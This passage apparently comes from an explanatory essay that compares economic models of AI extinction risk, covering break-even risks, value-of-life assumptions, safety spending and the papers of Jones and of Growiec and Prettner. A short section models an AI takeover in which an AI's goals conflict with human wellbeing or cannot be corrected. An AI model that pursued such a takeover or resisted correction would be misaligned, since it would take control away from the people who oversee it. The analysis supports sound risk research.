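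| Blackouts in Europe and the US | $2.3 trillion | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months, at a cost taken from outages of 8–16 hours | Costs may be very different when shortages last for months |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Estimates that a conflict over Taiwan would cost 1–10% of world GDP | Omits the cost of the fighting |
| AI security system paralyses the US | $13.3 trillion | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | Hurricanes destroy buildings, but locked computers don't |
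| Biological weapons throw the world into chaos | $14.4 trillion | The economic cost of Covid-19 | Omits the value of the lives lost |
| Shutdown of AI-run industry | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world GDP, as in the Great Depression | Covers one year, but the scenario lasts decades |
| Far deadlier pandemic | $120 trillion | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 each | Very low value per life |
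| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth, $487 trillion | Wealth doesn't measure the value of lives |

Only the two largest estimates assign a money value to deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, and valuing their lives at $10 million each would add $70 trillion to the $14.4 trillion. The estimate for the industrial shutdown is also much too low, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. Losing 15% of world output every year for twenty years, discounted at 5%, would cost about $208 trillion.

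The price for extinction has other problems. The wealth method counts land, buildings and shares, which are valuable because people want to use them, and it assigns no cost to the death of someone who owned nothing. Averaging the wealth figure with a value for lives makes little sense, because the two measure different things. Posner's figure also implies 12 billion lives, while the pandemic estimate uses a world population of 8 billion. At $50,000 each, 8 billion lives come to $400 trillion.

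World output is about $111 trillion a year, so $543.5 trillion is less than five years of output. In the section on growth, 20 years of 10% growth followed by a lasting lead was worth 86 years of output, discounted at 5%. With that prize and a loss of five years of output, the basic sum gives a break-even risk of about 95%. Hardly anyone would accept a 95% chance of extinction for faster growth, so $543.5 trillion is far too low a price for extinction to use in this sum.

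This matters less in a ranking, which is what Stix and colleagues wanted to produce. They charted the scenarios by severity and did not estimate their likelihood. The largest loss is about 180,000 times the smallest, so even if the price for extinction were ten times too high, extinction would still rank far above the theft or the blackouts. But it would fall below the deadlier pandemic if the pandemic estimate stayed the same. They describe economic impact as an imperfect measure and suggest that health or wellbeing might work better. They also leave out disempowerment that doesn't end in extinction, although the AI Impacts surveys cover it.

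### Who is counted

The total loss depends on whose lives are counted and the value placed on each one. The usual value of a statistical life (VSL), $10 million, comes from the United States. People in poorer countries pay less for safety because they have less money. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, the world average would be about $1.6 million, since world output per person is about a sixth of America's. The lower figure reflects what people can afford and doesn't mean that their lives matter less.

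Counting future generations can make the loss much larger. In one of his cases, Jones triples it by including a single future generation as large as the present one and valuing each of its members twice as highly. He doubles the value because the $10 million figure is for an American of about 40, who has only half a life left.

| Who is counted | Value per life | Total loss | Expected cost of a 1% risk |
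|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | $50,000 | $0.4 quadrillion | $4 trillion |
| American residents | $10 million | $3.4 quadrillion | $34 trillion |
| Everyone alive | $1.6 million | $13 quadrillion | $130 trillion |
| Everyone alive | $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $800 trillion |
| Everyone alive and one future generation | $10 million now, $20 million later | $240 quadrillion | $2,400 trillion |

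The largest loss in the table is 600 times the smallest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe about 170 times as high as the sceptics did. Two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe could therefore disagree about its expected cost by a larger factor than those groups disagreed about its probability. Counting everyone who might ever live could raise the loss without limit, which creates further problems.

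### What people would pay to reduce the risk

To decide how much to spend on safety, a government needs to know what a reduction in risk is worth to the people who would pay for it. Jones considers an average American who cares only about their own life. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to this person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

An AI company has much less reason than the public to pay for reducing the risk, because it bears only a small part of the loss. If a company would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, removing a 1% risk is worth $10 billion to it and $34 trillion to Americans as a whole. Jones suggests studying whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

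His condition for the best level of spending is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, which leaves 1 − s for consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

The condition comes from comparing two uses of a dollar. Spending it on safety lowers the person's chance of losing the value of the rest of their life, while spending it on consumption makes life a little better now. An extra dollar of consumption helps more when the person has less left to consume. At the best level of safety spending, the last dollar does the same amount of good in either use.

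For a rough answer, Jones sets η at 0.01, so spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. V is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States.

In the full model, the effectiveness of further spending depends on how much people have already spent. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that a total equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He also assumes that the risk is 1% and arrives all at once after ten years. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how his answer changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

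| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% without any spending | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% without any spending | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

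Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. For example, the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the maximum risk was raised to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best level was zero in 13% of the simulations.

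The best level of spending to reduce the risk is zero when even the first dollar reduces it too little to be worth spending. In Jones's model, this happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, if the removable share of the risk is a fifth of its baseline value, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

### A problem with the baseline

These percentages look too high by the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

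The mistake in the March 2025 version of the paper seems to be that Jones subtracts only one year of lost consumption, although people spend the money for ten years and the risk falls accordingly. Subtracting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With his other baseline assumptions, the best level of spending for a 1% risk is then zero. The best level is 15.8% for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. By coincidence, 5% and 10% are the AI Impacts medians that Jones cites.

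The rough calculation has the same problem. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it would be about 0.18% of GDP, or $50 billion, a year.

The baseline fails because reducing the risk costs more per life saved than the $10 million at which the government values a life. Spending a full year of American GDP, $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which saves 850,000 American lives on average, at $34 million each. Even the first dollars spent save lives at about $25 million each.

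In this case, whether to spend anything depends on who is counted. Including one future generation raises the best level of spending from zero to about 2.7% of GDP a year. Including the rest of the world also changes the result, because the same $29 trillion would save 20 million lives worldwide. That is about $1.5 million per life, slightly below the income-adjusted world average value of $1.6 million per life.

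### How much risk a dollar removes

All of these results depend on an assumption nobody can test about how much risk spending would remove. Jones has no data showing that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and he tries values from zero to 99% in his simulations. In an article for Stanford GSB, Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

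AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* makes a very rough estimate, for extinction risks in general, that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If this means 0.01 percentage points, the reduction would save 34,000 American lives on average, worth $340 billion. If one year of spending were enough, the benefit would be about 300 times the cost at the bottom of the range and a tenth of the cost at the top. Jones's baseline implies an average cost of about $1.2 trillion for the same reduction, which is towards the high end of the range.

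The cost of reducing risk further probably also rises as a government spends more, because it can fund the most promising work first. Jones assumes only a mild version of this effect. In his baseline, the first dollar is about 40% more effective than the average dollar in the first year's worth of GDP. Actual returns might fall much faster, since money can't quickly produce more skilled AI safety researchers.

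Suppose the first $10 billion removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, the next $100 billion removes 0.01 points, and the next $1 trillion removes another 0.01 points. At $10 million per American life, the first step is worth $1.7 trillion and the others are worth $340 billion each. A government should then spend $110 billion, because the third step would cost more than it is worth. That would be about 0.4% of American GDP, far less than 8%.

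Platypus Economics concludes from Jones's work that society should spend a lot more on AI safety. This is much easier to defend than a claim that society should spend a particular share of GDP, because it requires only that some cheap ways of reducing the risk remain unfunded. Spending 8% of GDP makes sense only if good opportunities remain even after society has spent trillions of dollars.

Some precautions cost little money but delay AI. Testing a system for another six months might need only a small team, yet it postpones whatever good the system would do. A budget for safety research doesn't include the value lost to this delay.

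### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show that people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death. The virus had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans reduced their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

The comparison shows that such sacrifices are possible, but whether they are worthwhile depends on how many deaths the precautions prevented. Four percent of American GDP was roughly $850 billion at the time, so the precautions cost $850,000 per life if they saved a million lives and $8.5 million per life if they saved only 100,000.

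Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. He and the economists Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated in an earlier model that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. That estimate supports spending more than 4%, but it isn't independent evidence because it relies on the same kind of VSL calculation as his paper on AI.

People also had reasons to act against Covid-19 that they don't have with AI. They could see hospitals filling up, and they could lower their own risk immediately by staying at home. Individuals can't do much to lower their own risk from AI, so any reduction has to come from companies and governments. The large fall in output during the pandemic was also brief, whereas Jones's baseline requires people to give up part of their income for ten years.

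### Using a value measured on tiny risks

Economists measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) from choices about very small risks of death, such as one in 100,000. Multiplying the VSL by a much larger risk can give a sum that people could not pay. By this method, for example, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to the average American.

The curve from the first section with risk aversion (γ) of 2 shows how much this matters. Suppose someone whose remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption makes equal payments over ten years to remove a risk completely. For a 1% risk, simple multiplication gives 1.8 years of consumption and the curve gives 1.5. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 18 years and the curve gives 6.4. Multiplication is a reasonable approximation for a 1% risk but greatly overstates what people would pay to remove a 10% risk.

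It may understate the value of preventing extinction for a different reason. Someone who buys a safer car reduces their own chance of death in a world where their children and friends would probably live on. If everyone dies, nobody is left to carry on anything the person cared about. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that a completely selfish person would treat the two risks alike, because either one ends their life. A person who cares about their descendants would treat them differently, because surviving children partly offset the loss from the person's own death, while extinction would kill the children too.

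The VSL also comes from people's choices about their own safety, so it leaves out what they would pay to protect strangers or to preserve languages, art and science. Economists can't observe how much people would pay to make extinction less likely, because no market for that exists.

### The case without future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many people reject its premise and the argument could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

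Shulman and Thornley start their estimate of the danger with figures from the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined chance of a catastrophe is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, they find that each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

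By the same method, AI alone accounts for a little over half of that, about 0.55% per American. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth $55,000 per person, or about $19 trillion for the country. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it assumes a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of humanity, and an existential one might kill nearly everyone. But the risk may vary from decade to decade, and Ord's 10% is a judgement. He multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe.

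Shulman and Thornley also claim that policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. This is plausible if a few cheap measures would remove most of the avoidable risk, but much less so if returns to spending diminish as slowly as Jones assumes. In the corrected version of his baseline, people who care only about themselves spend nothing on reducing the risk, while those who also count one future generation spend 2.7% of GDP.

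Some projects, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would mainly help people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists persuade the public to value these projects, and that governments then fund them to the extent the public is willing to support. This keeps the policy democratic, but future people count only as much as present voters want them to.

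### Several catastrophes at once

A government also has to protect people from pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, so it can't value each kind of protection in isolation. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth the cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be.

One reason is that every project takes money from the same people. If a government spent 15.8% of GDP on reducing each of three risks, it would spend 47% in total. People who had already given up a third of their income would value what remained much more highly, so the last project would need to remove more risk to be worthwhile.

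Removing one danger can also make it more valuable to remove another. Suppose two independent threats each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so humanity's chance of survival is 25%. Removing either threat raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the other as well raises it to 100%, a further gain of 50 points.

With smaller risks, this second effect nearly disappears. If two threats each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing one increases the benefit of removing the other by only about 1%. The strain on people's budgets will therefore usually matter more, provided the projects are expensive. A government that can reduce three risks for 0.1% of GDP each loses little by considering them separately.

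### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who learn that extinction is more likely may spend less on preventing it. The more they doubt that humanity will have a future, the less reason they have to make sacrifices for it.

In the simplest version of their model, a selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by

(1 − M) × (1 − m)

where M is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the person's own yearly risk of death from other causes. If m is 2% and M is zero, a benefit 40 years away counts for 45% of the same benefit now. If the person comes to believe that M is 1%, it counts for only 30%.

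Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family whose size stays constant, multiplies by 1 − M alone for each year of delay. This is because new births offset the family's ordinary deaths but not extinction. When this person's estimate of M rises from zero to 1%, the value of the benefit in 40 years falls from 100% to 67% of what it would be worth now. Caring about one's family makes people more patient overall, but extinction risk still makes them value future benefits less.

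This helps explain why a society that thinks it is in danger might neglect long-term problems. But greater danger doesn't always weaken the case for prevention, because prevention changes the danger itself. Growiec and Prettner recognise this exception. People who believe a measure will work can support it and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

How much the measure achieves also matters. Suppose people value a year of life at one unit and discount the future at 1% a year, in addition to any extinction risk. The future is then worth one divided by the sum of the discount rate and the annual extinction risk.

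| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future | Gain from removing the risk completely | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 4% | 20 | 80 | 0.4 |

A small reduction in yearly risk is worth less than a sixth as much when the risk is 4% as when it is 1%, because people will probably not live long enough to benefit from it. But removing the risk completely is worth more at 4% than at 1%. The paradox therefore applies to small reductions in a world that stays dangerous.

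Jones finds no such paradox because he assumes that the danger comes only once. In his model, a higher risk always raises the best level of spending, since anyone who survives has a safe future. His assumption is the better one if the danger from AI lasts only until people learn to build powerful systems safely, but Growiec and Prettner's is closer to the truth if every new generation brings a fresh risk. In that case, people may find it hard to care about making each new system only slightly safer.

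## How much extinction risk faster growth would justify

Whether the gamble on AI is worth taking depends on the break-even risk, the highest extinction risk that the benefits would justify. In the 2023 working-paper version of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones finds break-even risks for faster growth alone that range from about 2% to more than 90%, depending mostly on how much he assumes a very large income would improve people's lives.

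### One more year of AI

Suppose a government can switch on an AI that raises growth to a rate g but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. The government chooses how many years, T, to run it. To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then keep their higher consumption forever. If consumption today is 1,

consumption of survivors, c = e^(gT)

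chance of survival = e^(−δT)

The government wants the highest expected wellbeing, e^(−δT) × u(c). Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c), because everyone might lose the wellbeing they have. It also raises consumption at the rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. So it is worth continuing as long as

δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) converts them into years of consumption:

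δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption, which is about 6 for an average American today. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so the growth isn't worth the risk.

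Like the discount rate, population size cancels out, because a larger population would increase the gain and the loss by the same proportion.

The value of a year of life changes with income. With the utility curve from the first section,

v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is above 1

At today's income, v is 6 for every value of γ, so ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. As consumption rises, v rises too, and the government should stop when v reaches g/δ.

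With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the ratio g/δ is 10. Under log utility, 6 + log c reaches 10 when log c is 4. Consumption is then about 55 times its starting level, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c is 1.57, a 57% rise in consumption.

| γ | Years of AI, 1% hazard | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI, 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
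| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At a 2% hazard, g/δ is 5. A year of life starts out worth 6, so the government should never switch the AI on. Risk aversion doesn't affect this decision, because Jones uses the same starting value for every curve. For 10% growth, switching the AI on is worthwhile only at hazards up to 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, for all three values of γ.

How long the government runs the AI depends on its risk aversion. Under log utility, a lower yearly hazard leads it to accept more total risk, because it runs the AI for much longer. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, it would continue for 940 years, by which time consumption would have grown by a factor of more than 10^40, and accept a 61% chance of extinction. With greater risk aversion (γ = 2), the total risk it accepts never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and hazard.

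Jones also notes that poorer people would accept more risk. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start the AI at any hazard up to 4% a year. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse above 0.8%.

The simple model assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post, adds 2% growth in years when AI is not running and spreads the danger over time. In Jones's main example, with 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the best running time then falls from 37 years to 15 if γ is close to 1, and AI is no longer worth starting if γ is 2 or 3. Houlden describes the effect of ordinary growth as modest in most of the post's cases, but it is large in this example.

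### A one-time risk

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the beginning. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year forever. With AI it grows faster, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies as soon as the AI starts. The break-even risk is then

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Welfare is the sum of everyone's future wellbeing, discounted at an effective rate of 2% a year. Half of that comes from impatience, after an allowance for births, and half from the 1% of people who die each year. AI doesn't change the death rate in this version. (If it did, the break-even risk could be far higher.)

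With γ = 2, welfare per person is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + growth rate). This is 350 − 25 = 325 at 2% growth and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 at 10% growth. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth and for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. The column for 3% growth and the row for γ = 1.5 apply his formula to cases he doesn't report.

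| γ | 3% growth | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6.5% | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The economists in Karger's survey expect that rapid AI progress would add about one percentage point to long-run growth. Even if that increase lasted forever, it would justify an extinction risk of only 1.5% at γ = 2. For growth of 10%, the break-even risk at γ = 1.5 is 10%, the same as the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. If that median, 10% growth and the rest of Jones's model are all correct, the gamble is roughly even at γ = 1.5, bad at γ = 2 and good under log utility.

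The 7.1% for infinite consumption is simple enough to work out by hand. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, infinite consumption adds one unit to six, and people would risk 1/7 of the total to get it. But ordinary growth also moves people towards the ceiling, only more slowly. At 2% growth and an effective discount rate of 2%, it delivers half of the improvement anyway, in present value. AI adds only the other half:

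break-even risk = 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%

The 93% in the top row assumes a γ of 1.01, which sets an extremely high ceiling on wellbeing. When γ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption brings infinite wellbeing and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he gives more attention to values above 1.

A lower discount rate makes the government more cautious when utility is bounded. If the effective rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the 1/2 in the sum becomes about 1/5, because a patient government gives more weight to later years, when ordinary growth has already brought utility close to its bound. The break-even risk for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does the break-even risk.

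Under log utility and 10% growth, by contrast, greater patience raises the break-even risk. The same formula gives 36% at an effective discount rate of 2% and 60% at 0.55%. The welfare gap between fast and ordinary growth keeps widening, and a more patient government gives more weight to the later years, when the gap is widest. Concern for the distant future therefore favors caution only if there is a limit to how much good wealth can do, at least when AI brings only growth.

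### When the danger comes with an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about a wider range of disasters. They divide the path to extinction into four steps, each with its own probability:

- p₁, that someone builds transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂, that it takes over the world's important decisions;
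- p₃, that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start;
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when something later goes wrong.

The chance of doom is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of failing at each of the last two steps, p(doom) is 15%. These two figures are close, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. A single figure for p(doom) therefore leaves out much of what a government would need to know about the prize.

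The chance of a good takeover matters because Growiec and Prettner think that only a takeover would make growth explode. As long as people make the important decisions, they argue, human slowness limits the whole economy. They therefore link the prize to the danger more closely than Jones does. Their assumption is a strong one, since people could let machines run factories and laboratories while keeping control of armies and laws.

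Disaster could also come long after a takeover. An AI might pursue a measure of human welfare that omits something essential, such as breathable air, but do no harm until it invents a way to use less of it. It might fail to notice the side effects of rapid growth. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

To compare these futures, Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who adds up discounted wellbeing over time, weighted by the chance that humanity is still alive:

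W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × (C(t)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) dt

Here ρ is the discount rate, M(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, and C(t) is consumption. When γ is 1, the last term becomes log C(t). Consumption grows 1.75% a year without a takeover and 5% to 40% a year with one. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for 30% growth when the discount rate is 3%.

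| Danger | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction at once | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003% risk at once | Any risk | 1.2% | None |
| Certain extinction, but only after ... | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Yearly hazard that rises with consumption towards a maximum of ... | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5, which makes 0.28% their main estimate. (They once print it as 0.0028%, but their table and discussion give 0.28%.) They also try a hazard that rises without limit as consumption grows. At γ = 1.5, the planner would practically never accept it.

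The estimates for γ = 1.5 are nearly equivalent. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens more than 196 years from now makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future. In exchange for faster growth, the planner would therefore accept either about a 0.28% chance of extinction now or certain extinction in 196 years. Extinction in 50 years counts for 22% as much as extinction today, so the planner would accept a probability of it more than four times as high.

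Even such a cautious planner would accept certain extinction in 196 years because the discount rate is 3%. At a rate of 0.2%, the planner would accept extinction only if it were about 3,600 years away.

### Paying for complete safety

Growiec and Prettner then assume that nobody can stop AI and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make it completely safe. They use log utility for these estimates. With a higher γ, the planner would either refuse AI or give up almost all consumption.

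With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption. If there is also a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years, the figure is 93.9%. Avoiding certain extinction in 100 years is worth 92% of consumption, equivalent to $17.3 trillion a year for the United States, or 64% of its GDP.

These percentages are less extreme than they appear, because growth of 30% a year soon makes up for almost any fixed percentage cut in consumption. Giving up 87.5% divides consumption by eight, and growth at that rate multiplies it by eight in about seven years. People who gave up 87.5% forever would therefore follow the same path as in the full boom, about seven years later. They would still face severe hardship at the start, with only an eighth of their present consumption.

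Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. Their estimates don't show how much more it should spend, because they measure what a planner would pay for complete safety, which isn't available. Jones's 2025 paper, by contrast, includes an assumption about how much risk each dollar removes.

They overstate the case in claiming that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption even on the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. Their calculation gives the AI a 1% chance of being misaligned at once and a 1% chance of failing later, for a combined risk of about 2% if a takeover happens. To match LeCun's estimate, they also assume a 50% chance of transformative AI and a 1% chance that it then takes over. Those two steps cut the risk by a factor of 200, but the paper omits them when it calculates how much the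 planner would give up.

### Why the two papers' numbers are so far apart

In both papers, log utility can justify enormous risks, while a γ well above 1 justifies much smaller ones. Faster growth also adds little to the acceptable risk once utility has a ceiling. At γ = 1.5, raising growth from 5% to 40% a year lifts the risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept from 0.11% to 0.30%. At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 4.9% to 7.1%.

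At γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's break-even risk is 4.9%, more than 5,000 times as high as the 0.0009% that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept at a 3% discount rate. Both figures refer to a single event at the start, so the gap can't be explained by Growiec and Prettner's allowance for delayed disasters, which they emphasise as a difference from Jones. Their discount rate and ordinary growth rate differ only slightly from his.

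Nearly all of the gap comes from the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at 6 years of consumption to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, which they equate with bare subsistence, and derive everything else from the utility curve. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 appears to be a year's consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year.

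A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption under log utility, 432 years at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years at γ = 2. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but replaces these values with Jones's figure of 6 years of consumption.

| γ | Value of a year of life in their model | Risk their planner accepts | Risk accepted if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
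| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Using Jones's value of life raises their main estimate from 0.28% to 16%. Their conclusion that a planner would avoid AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends at least as much on the value of life as on risk aversion.

Jones's choice fits the evidence on how people value safety much better. If the 47,000 is in dollars, a year of life at γ = 1.5 is worth about $20 million. The value of a statistical life (VSL) for someone with 40 years left would then be about $800 million, roughly 80 times the usual $10 million, and people who valued their lives that highly would rarely travel by car.

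But his curve has a flaw at low levels of consumption. At γ = 2, it makes life worthless at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. A large part of humanity lives on less than that, and few of those people would say their lives aren't worth living. With a γ of 2 or more, the standard formula can't both match what Americans pay for safety and treat the lives of the poor as worth living. Matching the American evidence seems more important for a decision about AI, because AI would mostly move people up the curve, though a world government would have more reason to worry about the poor.

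### Does risk aversion over income apply to extinction?

In these models, with the value of life fixed at 6, γ affects how much extinction risk is justified only by determining how much better than today life could become. Although γ is called "risk aversion", it doesn't measure how much people dislike gambling with their lives. A 10% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of the future by 10%, however high γ is.

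Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time or how much more they work when wages rise. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, gives a typical estimate of about 1.5. Such evidence is useful for comparing incomes of $40,000 and $60,000, but it can't show whether wellbeing has a ceiling, or how high it is, because nobody in the data has come near one.

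New inventions might also raise the ceiling. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and devices. An AI that transformed science would presumably add many more. If these raised the ceiling from 7 to 9 in the example with γ = 2, the break-even risk for reaching it would rise from 1/7 (14%) to 3/9 (33%), leaving out ordinary growth. People's present choices about saving and work would be the same in either case.

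Growiec and Prettner acknowledge a related problem with the standard formula, which uses a single number to set both how willing people are to move consumption between years and how much existential risk humanity would accept. There is no obvious reason why the two should go together. They call the subject uncharted territory and advise caution about their results. They suggest a more general formula, Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. A planner who disliked the gamble itself, and not only its effect on the average outcome, would accept a lower risk than either paper calculates.

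Jones also objects that his own model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and he says allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk.

A biological argument supports their view. A population that loses a random tenth of its members in every generation can replace them and survive indefinitely, but one that faces a 10% chance of destruction in every generation has only a 12% chance of surviving twenty generations. Growiec and Prettner cite work by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson suggesting that evolution should favour greater caution about dangers that threaten everyone at once. This may explain why people feel as they do, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

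Growiec and Prettner suggest handling this extra caution by raising the discount rate. But when the danger is immediate, a higher rate can lead the planner to accept more risk. In their results for γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the rate from 1% to 3% increases the accepted risk from 0.22% to 0.28%. Multiplying the loss from extinction is more direct. Counting extinction as twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive and the end of their future consumption would roughly halve a small break-even risk.

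It is unclear how many people feel this extra aversion to extinction. ScienceAlert reports a study that asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst, but most also saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and losing 80% than between losing 80% and losing everyone. The loss of the whole species bothered them more when the question was about zebras. These answers offer some support for Jones's method, at least as a description of how people react to a simple question. They don't test it directly, since nobody had to choose between certain deaths and a chance of extinction.

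### Future people and digital people

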